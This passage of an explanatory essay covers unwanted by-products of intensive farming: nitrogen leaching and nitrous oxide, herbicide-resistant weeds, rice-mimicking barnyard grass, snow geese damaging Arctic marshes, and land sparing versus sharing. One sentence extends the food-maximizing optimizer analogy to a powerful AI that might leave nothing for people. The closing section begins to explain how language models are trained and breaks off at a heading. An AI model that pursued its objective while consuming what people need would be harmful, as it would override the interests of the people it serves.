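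A farmer who compares the mixture with a single variety for five years has a 77% chance of seeing no blight. In that case the mixture yields a tenth of a tonne less every year, and the farmer would reasonably drop it. Diversity raises average yield over the long run, but a short trial usually misses the years when diversity matters. A longer trial would help, but breeders release new varieties every few years and would have to delay all of them.

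Even a very long trial might not reveal the danger, because the danger depends on how widely farmers grow the variety. A fungus that can attack only one variety will spread slowly while that variety covers a few test plots among many others. Once the variety covers most of a country, the same fungus can move from field to field without a break. Farmers therefore adopt a variety based on results from conditions that no longer hold once it is widely grown.

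Individual farmers also receive only part of the benefit of diversity. A farmer who plants an unusual variety protects their own crop and slightly slows an epidemic for the neighbours, but bears the whole cost in ordinary years. In 1970 each grower could reasonably choose the best hybrid in the catalogue, but most of those hybrids shared a cytoplasm, and no one was responsible for that.

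## What does intensive farming produce that nobody wants?

Nobody wanted race T, the strain of fungus behind the 1970 corn blight, but it multiplied because of how farmers grew corn.

Farms produce unwanted things in two ways. In joint production, the work that increases the desired output also releases something else, as when nitrogen washes out of fertilized soil. In adaptation, living things evolve or spread to exploit the conditions that an optimizer creates, as race T did. The difference matters to anyone trying to reduce a by-product, because a weed population, unlike nitrogen in a ditch, changes in response to efforts to remove it.

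### Where the nitrogen goes

Plants need nitrogen to make protein, and most soils hold too little for a large harvest. Farmers add it as synthetic fertilizer and manure, or grow crops such as soybeans, whose roots house bacteria that take nitrogen from the air. *Cropland nutrient balance*, a statistical brief from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), compares these inputs with the nitrogen in the harvest. In 2023 crops removed 55% of the nitrogen that reached the world's cropland. The surplus was 85 million tonnes, or 54 kg per hectare.

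Farmers have become more efficient since the 1980s, when crops removed only 41%. But they now use about six times as much mineral fertilizer as in the 1960s, and the surplus has tripled. *Self-fertilizing crops* gives a lower share, 35%, because it counts only synthetic fertilizer.

Some of the surplus stays in the soil, and rain carries much of the rest away as nitrate, a form of nitrogen that dissolves easily. *Identifying the safe operating space for food systems* estimates that 70 million tonnes of nitrogen from all sources entered surface water in 2010 and 56 million leached into groundwater. Food production and the resulting sewage supplied about 70% of the nitrogen entering surface water and 80% of that entering groundwater.

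Soil microbes turn a small part of the nitrogen into nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas that also damages the ozone layer. *Global nitrous oxide budget (1980–2020)* (Tian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) estimates that agriculture's direct emissions rose from 2.2 million tonnes of nitrogen a year in 1980 to 3.9 million in 2020. The gas lasts for more than a century, so it accumulates. Air contained about 270 parts per billion in 1750 and 339.8 in April 2026, according to *Trends in Atmospheric Nitrous Oxide (N2O)* (2026), a record kept by NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency. Patra, Western and Prinn (2026) report that the concentration grew by 0.68 parts per billion a year in 2001–2005 and by 1.15 in 2019–2023.

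Nitrogen from Midwestern fields also flows down the Mississippi into the Gulf of Mexico, where it fertilizes algae. The algae die and sink, and their decay uses up the oxygen near the seabed. Fish and shrimp leave, and animals that can't move away may die. According to LSU's *2026 ‘Dead Zone’ May Remain Three Times Larger than the Goal* (2026), the amount of nitrogen in the river in May controls the size of that summer's low-oxygen zone.

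In late July 2026, scientists measured the zone at only 1,332 square miles, one of the smallest areas in 40 years of surveys. NOAA (2026) had forecast 7,027. Tropical Storm Bertha had stirred oxygen down to the seabed just before the survey, so the small area doesn't mean that farms lost less nitrogen. The five-year average of 3,745 square miles is a better guide, and it is almost twice the official goal for 2035. States upstream have met their 2025 target for reducing nitrogen, but that target was only an interim step.

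### The last kilograms of fertilizer

The farm model with hedges assumed that each hectare of wheat loses a fixed amount of fertilizer, but real losses depend heavily on how much the farmer applies. *Rotating maize reduces the risk and rate of nitrate leaching* (Pasley, Nichols and colleagues, 2021) calibrated a computer model of crops and soil with measurements from eight field studies in the American Midwest, then simulated 20 years of farming at seven fertilizer rates, from 0 to 300 kg of nitrogen per hectare.

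On fields that grow maize every year, yield stopped rising once fertilizer reached an average of about 111 kg. A field with no fertilizer still leached 6 kg of nitrogen, which came from decaying plant material and the soil. Each kilogram of fertilizer added 0.08 kg of leaching up to a rate of 129 kg, and 0.6 kg above that rate. Those averages give the following losses.

| Nitrogen applied (kg/ha) | Maize yield | Nitrogen leached (kg/ha) |
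|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lowest | 6 |
| 111 | Maximum | 15 |
| 129 | Maximum | 16 |
| 180 | Maximum | 47 |

Raising the nitrogen rate from 111 to 180 kg adds no grain and triples the leaching. Until yield peaks, the crop takes up most of the extra nitrogen. After that, the soil can hold a little more, and then most of each additional kilogram washes out.

Pasley and colleagues drew the yield response as two straight lines, which makes the peak sharper than it is in a field and places it at a lower rate than a smooth curve would. *Maximum soil organic carbon storage in Midwest U.S. cropping systems* fitted smooth curves to trials in Iowa and put the peak for continuous maize at 200 to 269 kg. The numbers in the table are therefore a poor guide for any particular farm, but other evidence supports the pattern. *Optimizing Agronomic, Environmental, Health and Economic Performances in Summer Maize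 Production* describes a 12-year trial of five rates on the North China Plain. The largest harvest came from an average of 160 kg, while local farmers usually applied 250 kg. The lower rate also reduced the potential to over-fertilize water by 42% per tonne of grain.

The previous year's crop also matters. When maize alternates with soybeans, its yield peaks at about 70 kg of fertilizer, and leaching doesn't speed up until 116 kg. A farmer who misjudges the crop's needs by 40 kg will do much less harm on such a field than on one that grows maize every year.

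### Why farmers apply too much

A farmer who knew exactly how much fertilizer the crop needed would stop before the yield peaked, because the last few kilograms cost more than the extra grain is worth. Iowa State University (2025) reports that the most profitable rate is always below the rate that maximizes yield. It is also always above the rate that would be best if farmers had to pay for the damage from nitrate and nitrous oxide.

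But farmers don't know exactly what the crop needs, because that depends on the soil and on future weather. In the simulations of continuous maize, the rate at which yield peaked ranged from 66 to 170 kg. Field trials vary even more. *A new perspective when examining maize fertilizer nitrogen use efficiency, incrementally* examined three sets of trials and found that the most profitable rate varied by at least 110 kg within each set, and by as much as 202 kg.

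To illustrate the effect of this uncertainty with invented prices, suppose that each kilogram of nitrogen the crop can use adds $6 of grain, fertilizer costs $1 per kilogram, and the crop is equally likely to be able to use any amount from 66 to 170 kg. Another kilogram is worth buying as long as there is more than a one-in-six chance that the crop can use it. The farmer therefore applies 153 kg, although the crop can use only 118 kg on average. At the leaching rates above, the field loses about 31 kg.

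If a tax doubled the price of fertilizer, the farmer would stop at 135 kg, where the chance is one in three. Leaching would fall by a third, to about 20 kg, and the average harvest would fall by $26 of grain per hectare, perhaps 1 or 2% of a good Midwestern crop. Leaching falls much more than the harvest because the farmer was buying the last kilograms as insurance, and in most years the crop did not need them.

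### Danish nitrogen rules

Denmark has tried something similar with regulation. From the mid-1980s, its governments required farms to build larger manure stores, restricted manure spreading in seasons when few crops grow, and limited how much nitrogen each crop could receive. Farmers also had to count much of the nitrogen in their manure towards the limit, which gave them a reason to use manure carefully and buy less fertilizer.

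*Policies for agricultural nitrogen management* (Dalgaard, Hansen and colleagues, 2014) reports that the nitrogen surplus on Danish farms fell from about 170 kg per hectare to less than 100 over 30 years. Nitrogen leaching from the root zone halved, while Denmark remained a large exporter of pork and dairy products. Much of the reduction cost little because farmers had been treating manure as waste.

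Further cuts were harder. In 1998 Denmark lowered the limits to about 10% below the most profitable rate, and the gap widened as improved varieties could use more nitrogen. The protein content of Danish wheat fell, and farmers objected. The government raised the limits from 2016, although most Danish coastal waters still didn't meet European standards.

Elsewhere it is harder to tell how much the rules achieved. Europe's nitrogen surplus fell by 39% between the 1980s and the 1990s, which FAO attributes partly to a 1991 European law on nitrates and partly to the collapse of the Soviet Union. Tian and colleagues report that Europe's direct farm emissions of nitrous oxide declined, then levelled off by the 2000s. *Scenario analysis of nitrogen surplus typologies in Europe* finds that cutting fertilizer by another 20% might not be enough to meet the European Union's goals for 2030. The regions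 with the largest surpluses get most of their nitrogen from manure, which a rule about fertilizer doesn't cover.

### Weeds that survive the spray

Weeds are a different kind of problem because farmers already want fewer of them. A maize grower doesn't need a tax as a reason to kill waterhemp, a tall American weed that competes with the crop. But killing most of a weed population changes the plants that remain.

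The Weed Science Society of America (WSSA) explains herbicide resistance as ordinary natural selection. A few plants in a large population may happen to carry a gene that protects them from a herbicide. Spraying kills the other plants, and the survivors produce most of the next generation's seed.

Herbicide resistance can spread quickly. Suppose that one weed in 100,000 is resistant and that a herbicide kills 99% of susceptible weeds but no resistant ones. Each spraying then multiplies the ratio of resistant to susceptible plants by 100. After three sprayings, one generation apart, resistant plants outnumber the rest by ten to one. If the herbicide killed only half of the susceptible plants, reaching the same ratio would take about 20 sprayings. An effective herbicide therefore selects for resistance faster than a poor one. Seed left in the soil from before the spraying began slows the process,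 because it keeps producing mostly susceptible plants.

The *International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database* (Heap, 2026) lists 548 cases of herbicide resistance in 275 weed species. A case is one species that resists one way of attacking a plant's chemistry. Chemists have found 31 such ways, and weeds have evolved resistance to 21 of them. Heap's earlier survey, *The occurrence of herbicide-resistant weeds worldwide*, recorded 183 resistant types in the mid-1990s, and *Global perspective of herbicide-resistant weeds* (2014) counted 404 cases. Scientists have reported about a dozen new cases a year since the 1990s. Some of the growth may come from more people looking for resistance, and the count doesn't show how much land each case affects.

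Resistance to several herbicides at once is more serious for farmers. In November 2025 the International Herbicide-Resistant Weed Database added a population of Palmer amaranth in North Carolina that resists five kinds of herbicide. AgWeb's *End of an Era?* reports that some waterhemp in Illinois now survives glufosinate, which many farmers had regarded as the last dependable spray for emerged plants.

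A farmer can delay resistance by mixing two herbicides. If one plant in 100,000 resists the first, one in 100,000 resists the second, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in ten billion resists both. But some weeds have evolved enzymes that break down several herbicides, including ones they have never been exposed to, so a mixture gives much less protection against those plants.

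### A weed that looks like rice

Weeds were adapting to farmers long before anyone made herbicides. Barnyard grass usually sprawls along the ground and has red stems, but one form found in Asian rice paddies grows upright with green stems, so its seedlings look like rice. *Hiding in plain sight*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a 2019 genetic study that attributes the resemblance to hand weeding. Farmers pulled up the plants that stood out and missed the ones that looked like the crop, so over hundreds of generations the weed came to look more like rice. Biologists call this Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian botanist Nikolai Vavilov.

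Springer Nature Communities' *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* reports that barnyard grass that looks like rice split off from other barnyard grass about 1,000 years ago, when the population of the Yangtze region was growing and a fast-ripening rice allowed two harvests a year. The researchers grew more than 800 samples from China in an experimental paddy, three times each, and recorded their shapes, then repeated the work the next year with about 250. They then compared the genomes of plants that did and didn't look like rice. Selection had left traces near 87 genes that probably affect the plant's form, including one that controls how far its shoots lean outwards.

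Nobody recorded what medieval farmers pulled up, so the role of weeding is an inference. A comparison with the United States supports it. Ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed there, but the mimic has never become widespread in the main rice-growing region. Kenneth Olsen, one of the researchers, suspects that this is because American growers use machines, which kill weeds whatever they look like.

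Herbicides don't depend on a plant's appearance either, and the researchers wonder whether barnyard grass is now losing its disguise. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species* reports several herbicide-resistance mutations in a collection of barnyard grasses from 16 rice-producing countries.

### Geese that outgrew their marshes

Adaptation can also happen without genetic change. Lesser snow geese breed in the Canadian Arctic and used to winter mainly in marshes along the Gulf of Mexico. During the twentieth century they moved into rice fields, and then into maize stubble and young wheat farther north. Like woodpigeons on oilseed rape, they found more winter food on farmland than wild plants had ever provided.

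*The embarrassment of riches* (Jefferies, Rockwell and Abraham, 2003) reports that winter counts of geese in the middle of the continent roughly tripled between about 1970 and the late 1990s. Farm food was a major cause, but wildlife refuges and a fall in the share of geese that hunters shot also contributed.

In spring the geese dig up the roots of marsh plants around Hudson Bay. Without plants to shade the ground, more water evaporates, leaving the soil too salty for the marsh to regrow. *Arctic Ecosystems in Peril* (Batt, 1997) estimated that about a third of the salt marsh along Hudson Bay and James Bay had been destroyed. Farmers would not have noticed the damage because the nearest maize field was hundreds of miles away.

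The United States and Canada loosened their hunting rules in 1999 to reduce the flock. Alisauskas, Rockwell and colleagues (2011), in *Harvest, survival, and abundance of midcontinent lesser snow geese*, found that hunters still took too small a share to stop its growth. But Weegman, Alisauskas and colleagues (2022), in *Local population collapse of Ross's and lesser snow geese*, report that one large Arctic colony collapsed, mainly because too few young birds joined it.

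### What predicts bulk production?

For joint products, the amount of activity is a reasonable first guess at how much by-product results. More nitrogen generally means more nitrous oxide. But harvests are a poor guide to nitrogen losses, because a field given 111 kg of nitrogen and a field given 180 kg can produce the same amount of grain. The amount of nitrogen beyond what the crop can use predicts the loss better.

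Farmers pay for the nitrogen fertilizer they waste but not for the damage it does downstream, so wasting it costs them little. Where fertilizer is scarce or expensive, they waste less. Africa had a nitrogen surplus of 13 kg per hectare in 2023, compared with 95 kg in Asia. But a small surplus isn't always a good sign. African harvests also remove more phosphorus and potassium than farmers put back, which gradually exhausts the soil.

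Adaptation requires a living population with some useful variation, and an opportunity or threat that lasts long enough for the variation to spread. Waterhemp meets these conditions well, because a single plant can produce hundreds of thousands of seeds and farmers spray the same fields every year. The corncockle never adapted to better seed cleaning. We can predict with some confidence that a method used everywhere will eventually favour something that survives it, but predicting which species is much harder.

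### By-products that people welcome

Some by-products are good. Fertilized maize grows more roots and stalks, which farmers leave in the field, and part of their carbon stays in the soil instead of returning to the air. In the Iowa trials, the soil stored the most carbon at about the nitrogen rate that maximized yield. Applying more would have increased leaching without making the plants larger. The birds of older farmland were also a good by-product for people who liked hearing them.

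Even weeds' mimicry of crops has been useful. Vavilov argued that rye began as a weed in fields of wheat and barley. Harvesting and sowing favoured rye plants that ripened with the crop and held on to their seeds. On cold, poor land the rye often outgrew the wheat, and farmers eventually began to sow it on purpose.

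## Does higher yield leave more land for nature?

The methods that wash nitrogen into rivers also produce more food from each hectare, so farmers can grow the same harvest on less land. If the land they no longer needed became forest or meadow, intensive farming might do wildlife more good than harm. This is the case for land sparing, which means farming a small area at high yield and leaving the rest for nature. The alternative is land sharing, which means farming a larger area at lower yield, with hedges, patches of native plants and less spraying, so wildlife can live among the crops.

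Biologists have good evidence that many species need wild land. Whether higher yields lead people to leave more land wild is largely an economic question.

### The density-yield model

Green, Cornell and colleagues (2005) set out the standard way to compare the two policies in *Farming and the Fate of Wild Nature*. For each species, they plot density (individuals per hectare) against yield, counting wild land as zero yield. They then fix the amount of food a region must produce and look for the yield that gives the species its largest total population.

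Suppose a region has 100 hectares and needs 100 units of food. If each hectare yields 1 unit, farmers must use the whole region. If each yields 2, they can grow the food on 50 hectares and leave the other 50 wild. Here is how three imaginary species would fare.

| Species | Density on wild land | Density at yield 1 | Density at yield 2 | Total under sharing | Total under sparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
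| Sensitive | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Tolerant | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 80 | 50 |
| Farmland | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 100 | 10 |

The sensitive species has 20 individuals under sharing, at 0.2 on each of 100 hectares, and 50 under sparing, all on the wild land. The tolerant species does better under sharing because low-intensity farming reduces its numbers only slightly. The farmland species, which resembles the little bustard of Spain's fallow fields, would lose nine tenths of its population if farmers switched from sharing to sparing.

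If *A* is the region's area, *F* the food it needs, *y* the yield and *d*(*y*) the density at that yield, the total population is

*A* × *d*(0) − *F* × [*d*(0) − *d*(*y*)] / *y*

The last fraction is the number of individuals lost per unit of food, and the best yield minimizes it. *Land Sparing and Land Sharing in a Heterogeneous Landscape* (Meunier, 2026) describes the ecological problem in the same way. For the sensitive species, the loss per unit of food is 0.8 at yield 1 and 0.5 at yield 2. For the tolerant species, it is 0.2 at yield 1 and 0.5 at yield 2. The two policies would tie for a species with a density of 0.5 at yield 1.

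Sparing is therefore better for species that disappear as soon as farming begins, and sharing for those that survive until it becomes intensive. Some species do best at an intermediate yield. If a species' density is 0.6 at yield 1, 0.55 at yield 1.25 and zero at yield 2, its total population is 60, 64 and 50 respectively.

The amount of food needed doesn't change which yield is best, but it can rule some yields out. A region that needed 150 units could not grow them at yield 1, even if that yield would be best for its wildlife.

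### What field studies found

Few studies measure everything required to use the model. Researchers have to count each species separately on wild land and on farms of every intensity, and find out how much food the farms produce.

*Reconciling Food Production and Biodiversity Conservation* (Phalan, Onial and colleagues, 2011) compared landscapes in Ghana and northern India that were as similar as possible except in how intensively people farmed them. Ben Phalan spent 15 months in Ghana surveying wildlife and measuring yields and profits, and Malvika Onial did the same in India, according to a University of Cambridge feature. The team then fitted density-yield curves for about 600 species of birds and trees.

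In both countries, farming harmed more species than it benefited, and most species would have larger populations under sparing than under sharing. Sparing was especially valuable for species with small global ranges. The study compared different places at one time, so it could not show what would happen to a particular forest as farming intensified around it.

Later studies used the same method on other continents. Balmford, Bateman and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainable high-yield farming is essential for bending the curve of biodiversity loss*, brought together results for 1,766 species, including butterflies, beetles and grasses. Most of these species would do best under the most extreme sparing, because even low-yield farming sharply reduces their numbers. Hulme and colleagues (2013), in *Conserving the Birds of Uganda's Banana-Coffee Arc*, found that most birds harmed by farming would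 do better under sparing, while more of those that gain from farming would do better under sharing.

After thousands of years of farming, Europe has many species that benefit from low-yield farmland. The best plans for Europe also include some land that farmers manage at low yield for these species, but they still raise yields on most farmland to make room.

Augustiny, Frehner and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical evidence supports neither land sparing nor land sharing*, are more cautious. They found 57 relevant studies, but only 17 had enough information to compare sparing with sharing. Many of the others had not measured food production. The 17 studies made 27 comparisons. A mixture of sparing and sharing was best in 14 of them, sparing in 11 and sharing in 2.

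Most of those comparisons concerned a narrow group of animals. Nineteen dealt with tropical forest birds and none with fungi or microbes, according to *Biodiversity can be protected through sustainable agriculture and suitable habitats* (2025), a summary from FiBL, the Swiss organic farming institute where some of the researchers work. Augustiny and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too sparse to favour either policy in general. Another review, *Biodiversity conservation through land sparing or sharing*, also finds that the answer varies with the species, the habitat and the definitions used.

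The reviews disagree partly about labels. Balmford and colleagues treat Europe's three-part plans as a version of sparing, whereas Augustiny and colleagues would presumably call them a mixture. Sharing alone rarely came out best in either review. But tropical forest birds are among the animals most likely to need unbroken habitat, so they are a poor guide to what soil life or meadow plants need.

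Beillouin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond yields*, object to the assumption that more wildlife on farms must mean lower yields, citing an analysis of 43 papers in which more varied farming sometimes increased both. Balmford, Bateman and colleagues (2025), in *Why a nuanced, pragmatic focus on yields is essential*, reply that the most common result in that analysis was more biodiversity but lower yield. The joint gains also appeared only in measures based on the number of species, which can stay the same when common species replace rare ones.

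Both outcomes are possible, as in the earlier farm model, where some hedge increased the harvest and too much reduced it. A farmer who knew which changes would help both yield and wildlife would already have a reason to make them. The two conflict once no such changes are left to make.

### Farm harder or farm more land?

In *Geography and availability of natural habitat determine whether cropland intensification or expansion*, Ceaușu, Leclère and Newbold (2025) ask whether it is better to raise yields or plough up some of the remaining natural vegetation when a farmed landscape must produce 1% more food.

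They used a large database of wildlife surveys to model how yield and natural habitat affect the number of species, the number of individuals, and the average range size of the species present. Average range size rises when widespread species replace local ones, so a low value is better. They then applied the models to every square of a world map where maize, soybeans, wheat or rice is grown. The table gives the share of each crop's area where raising yields did less harm than ploughing more land.

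| Crop | Number of species | Number of individuals | Range size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 29% | 41% | 74% |
| Soybean | 83% | 36% | 71% |
| Wheat | 64% | 34% | 72% |
| Rice | 57% | 63% | 48% |

Neither method was better everywhere, and which one was better often depended on how biodiversity was measured. In much of the tropics, higher maize and soybean yields were associated with more individual animals and plants, but these tended to belong to widespread species. A landscape can gain many common birds while losing a few species that live nowhere else.

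These results count against assuming that higher yields are harmless to nearby species. The models predict that nearly three quarters of the map squares would lose species if farmers everywhere raised yields to the highest level attainable in their region. But the results don't refute the case for sparing, because Ceaușu and colleagues measured local wildlife rather than the risk that a species would die out, and their main comparison did not include returning any farmland to nature. They also found that farming does great damage in landscapes that are still mostly wild, and they advise against expanding into them.

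The density-yield model also assumes that a hectare of wild land supports the same wildlife whatever surrounds it. But Ceaușu and colleagues found that natural vegetation had 11% fewer species in landscapes that were less than 30% natural than in those that were more than 70% natural. Bueno, Mendenhall and colleagues (2026) likewise found that forest remnants lose fewer bird species when the surrounding landscape is of high quality.

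In the example, the sensitive species has 50 individuals on 50 spared hectares. If isolation reduced its density to 0.4 individuals per hectare, only 20 would remain, the same number as under sharing. Pollution can do similar damage. Beillouin and colleagues note that nitrogen from fertilizer travels through the air and changes distant ecosystems, as it did on the Park Grass plots at Rothamsted.

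High-yield farms don't always pollute more per tonne. Balmford and colleagues compared British dairy systems and found that those using less land per litre of milk tended to lose less soil. But among 74 British pig farms, those using less land tended to use more antimicrobial drugs. A few of the pig farms did well on both measures, and the labels on their meat did not predict which ones.

### Good land and poor land

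In the example, every hectare is equally fertile. Meunier's model lets fertility vary, so the same effort produces more food on some fields than on others. Farmers then work the best land hardest, and the poorest land is not worth farming.

Differences in land quality are another reason to concentrate production. According to the government-commissioned National Food Strategy, as reported by FarmingUK, the least productive third of England's farmland provides only 15% of its output. If farmers gave up that third, the remaining land would have to produce about 18% more to keep total output the same. If all the land were equally productive, the remaining land would have to produce 50% more.

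Meunier asks how farming should change as society places more value on wildlife, if total food production must stay the same. If the first bit of farming does most of the damage, farmers should abandon some of the poorest fields and farm the best ones more intensively. This remains true when damage rises in proportion to effort, and even when it accelerates slightly. Sharing becomes the better policy only when damage accelerates strongly. Farming the best land less intensively then saves a lot of wildlife, so farmers should spread out over more land.

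The result changes if production can fall. With a fixed food price, valuing wildlife more means farming less land and farming the rest less intensively, whatever the shape of the damage curve. The dispute between sparing and sharing arises from having to produce a set amount of food. But if a region produces less and demand for food stays the same, other regions have to grow the difference.

Meunier's advice to retire the poorest fields also assumes that a retired field's value to wildlife does not depend on its fertility. A plan that spared only thin upland soils would do little for species that live in fertile valleys.

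### Rebound

A higher yield lowers the cost of growing a tonne of food. At the old price, farmers can now profit from land that was too poor or too remote, so they have a reason to clear more of it. But as they sell more food, the price falls, and some of that land stops being worth farming. When farmers respond to higher yields by producing more, farmland shrinks by less than it could have, which economists call rebound. If the farmed area grows instead, this is called a Jevons effect, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

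Which of these happens depends largely on how much more people buy when food gets cheaper. Let *e* be the percentage increase in purchases when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that a hectare costs the same to farm as before and that the price falls in line with the cost per tonne. If yield is multiplied by *m*, purchases are multiplied by *m*ᵉ, and the land needed is multiplied by

*m*ᵉ / *m*

If yields double and *e* is 0.3, which Meunier treats as a realistically low value for food, farmland shrinks to 62% of its former area instead of 50%. If *e* is 1, farmland stays the same size, and if *e* is 1.5, it grows by 41%.

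Globally, *e* is usually low for staple foods, because people in rich countries don't eat twice as much bread when it becomes cheap. It can be very high for one district that sells to a world market, because the district's extra harvest hardly affects the price. Rebound should therefore be worse locally than globally. FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025* reports this pattern for the green revolution, the spread of high-yielding cereals from the 1960s, which saved much more land globally than locally.

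Some estimates of the land saved are modest. In their reply, Balmford and colleagues cite a 2013 study which found that green revolution research had kept 18 to 27 million hectares out of farming, less than 2% of the world's cropland. Dividing today's harvest by 1960 yields would give a far larger number, because this assumes people would have bought just as much food at much higher prices.

Results from individual places vary.

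- In Malawi, farmers who received help to grow more maize cleared forest more slowly. Those who received help with tobacco, an export crop, did not.
- In Zambia, cheap access to better maize seed generally slowed clearing, while access to fertilizer had a weak effect in the opposite direction.
- In the Peruvian Amazon, villages with more fertile floodplain soil earned more from rice and cleared less old forest.

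Balmford and colleagues conclude that rebound is common but Jevons effects are rare. Beillouin and colleagues think this underestimates the problem, and cite research on tropical dry forests and Indonesian oil palm. They add that cheaper food can increase consumption and so lead to clearing far from the farms where yields rose. In their reply, Balmford and colleagues point out that higher yields can also reduce clearing elsewhere, since extra food from one region may replace food that another region would have grown.

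In the 100-hectare example, if people farm half of the 50 spared hectares, the sensitive species falls from 50 to 25, which is still more than the 20 it would have under sharing. Sharing becomes better once people farm more than 30 of the spared hectares, a rebound of 60%. Balmford and colleagues report that a reanalysis of the Ghana and India data put the threshold at about 70%.

If half the spared land is farmed, however, the region produces 150 units of food instead of 100. If the extra 50 units replaced the harvest from 50 hectares of low-yield farmland elsewhere, and those hectares returned to nature, the sensitive species could gain 40 individuals there. There would be no such gain if the extra food only lowered food prices and people ate or wasted more.

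### Leakage

Leakage occurs when protecting land or farming it more gently in one place moves production to another. China restricted logging in its natural forests in 1997, and its timber imports eventually rose by 15% as a result, according to Balmford and colleagues. Many of the imports came from tropical regions with far more species.

Suppose farmers in the 100-hectare region switched all of its land from yield 2 to yield 1. The sensitive species would increase from zero to 20 individuals, which local birdwatchers would notice, but the region would produce 100 fewer units of food. If farmers elsewhere replaced all of that food by clearing 50 hectares of wild land and farming it at yield 2, the species would lose 50 individuals. The switch helps the species overall only if farmers elsewhere replace fewer than 40 of the missing 100 units in this way.

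Organic farming lowers yields by at least 19 to 25%, and the European Union wants a quarter of its farmland to be organic by 2030. EU crop imports caused about 11 million hectares of deforestation abroad between 1990 and 2014. Balmford and colleagues estimate that a tonne of food imported into Britain contributes 2.1 times as much to extinctions as a tonne grown there. The ratio is 2.0 for potatoes but only 1.1 for wheat, so the risk from replacing domestic harvests with imports depends heavily on the crop.

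Demand also affects how much production moves elsewhere. FiBL says that a third of food production in industrialized countries is wasted and that 60% of the European Union's arable land grows animal feed. If people wasted less food and ate less meat, Europe could farm less intensively without causing more land to be cleared in Brazil. Balmford and colleagues agree that both changes are essential, but they cite several global models in which farmland still expands much further without higher yields, even with bold changes to diet and waste.

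Beillouin and colleagues add that trade rules can reduce leakage. The European Union has adopted a law meant to keep products linked to deforestation off its market. Such a law could stop Europe's purchases from causing clearing, but exporters might still sell food from newly cleared land elsewhere.

### England's set-aside land

From 1992 to 2007, most English cereal growers had to take part of their land out of food production. European governments introduced this policy, called set-aside, to reduce grain surpluses, with no stated aim of helping wildlife. The required share varied between 5% and 15% of the cereal area, and farmers chose which land to set aside.

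Officials changed the required share of set-aside land for reasons unrelated to birds, so the policy worked somewhat like an experiment. In *Biodiversity-food trade-offs when agricultural land is spared from production*, Palmer, Groom and colleagues (2026) compared changes in set-aside with changes in bird counts. An extra 100 hectares of set-aside was associated with a 1 to 2% increase in both the number of birds and the number of species. The additional species tended to be close relatives of those already there, so the variety of evolutionary lineages fell slightly.

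The land under cereals fell by 7 to 9%, but cereal output fell by no more than 2%. Average yield rose by 5 to 10%, probably because farmers had mostly set aside their worst land. Suppose a farm has 90 hectares yielding 8 tonnes each and 10 hectares yielding 4. Setting aside the poor fields reduces the cultivated area by 10% and the harvest by about 5%. The average yield rises from 7.6 to 8 tonnes, although no field produces more than before.

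These figures suggest that England gained some birds while losing very little food production, which would have left little production to move abroad. But the figures are uncertain. In an earlier version of the analysis, Palmer, Groom and colleagues (2022) estimated that output had fallen by 10 to 17%. Both versions compare farms before and after 1992, and Europe cut its support prices for cereals in the same reform, so set-aside may not explain the whole change.

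The birds might have gained more from a scheme designed for them. Farmers could move their set-aside to different fields, and they moved up to half of it after a single year, which gave plants and insects little time to establish themselves. Yet breeding birds seem to have preferred these temporary plots to the permanent ones, which farmers tended to put on poor soil or in awkward corners, where land was cheapest to spare.

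### Does unneeded land stay wild?

Land sparing in the density-yield model depends on fixing the amount of food in advance. If yields double to 2 units per hectare, an optimizer that must supply 100 units as cheaply as possible farms only 50 of 100 hectares. An optimizer that maximizes food farms all 100, produces 200 units and eliminates the sensitive species. Both are equally efficient, so we can't tell from efficiency alone whether an optimizer will leave anything for wildlife or, in the case of a powerful AI, for people.

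Farmers behave more like the first optimizer because their customers can eat only so much, so at some point growing another tonne no longer pays. But land not needed for food can have other uses. Set-aside rules let farmers grow non-food crops, such as fast-growing trees for fuel. Balmford and colleagues warn of rising demand for land to produce bioenergy and building timber. FarmingUK reports the National Food Strategy's estimate that about 21% of England's farmed land will have to be partly rewilded or used for biofuel to meet Britain's climate targets. A biofuel plantation would count as land freed from food production, but it might be of little use to woodland birds.

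Land sometimes returns to nature because nobody can make money from it, as on abandoned hill farms where trees have grown back. That protection ends when prices rise or someone finds a new use for the land. Legal protection can end too, as it did for Spain's fallow fields.

Advocates of sparing have long recognized this problem. In *Land for Food & Land for Nature?*, Balmford, Green and Phalan (2015) favoured sparing but left open whether there were fair and practical ways to tie higher yields to habitat protection. According to the University of Cambridge, a later paper led by Phalan called for using higher yields deliberately to free land for wildlife. Beillouin and colleagues object that spared land remains open to logging, roads and towns unless it has legal protection and the support of local people, a point Balmford and colleagues accept.

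Several projects have helped farmers while reducing deforestation. In Benin, giving smallholders formal rights to their land encouraged them to invest in it and reduced deforestation by a fifth. On the Philippine island of Palawan, irrigation for lowland rice drew workers down from the hills, and clearing there slowed. Smallholders in the eastern Amazon who received technical advice doubled their incomes and cleared 80% less forest. Around the Gola forest in Sierra Leone, cocoa growers who gained training and access to overseas buyers also cleared much less.

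Paying farmers to give land up to nature may be cheaper than paying them to farm it less intensively. When researchers asked British farmers to choose between hypothetical schemes, the farmers wanted more money per hectare to give land up. But each hectare given up would do so much more for wildlife and carbon storage that taxpayers could reach the same targets for about half the cost.

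## What happens to properties of AI models that training does not reward?

Setting land aside works because a farmer can keep a wood and a wheat field apart. The properties of an AI model are harder to separate because they all depend on the same large set of numbers, called parameters. In that respect, a model is more like a dairy cow, whose fertility changes when breeders select for milk.

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, calculates how likely each possible next word is in a text. Developers first adjust its parameters until it predicts a huge collection of writing well, a stage called pretraining. They can then train it further in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers written by people or by other models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, usually several to each question, and a grader gives each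 one a score, called the reward. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that checks the result. Training makes answers that scored above the average for their question slightly more probable and the others slightly less, then repeats this with new questions. If the grader checks only the final number in an answer to a maths problem, the answer's politeness, length and choice of words are unvalued features.

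### How an unrewarded trait spreads

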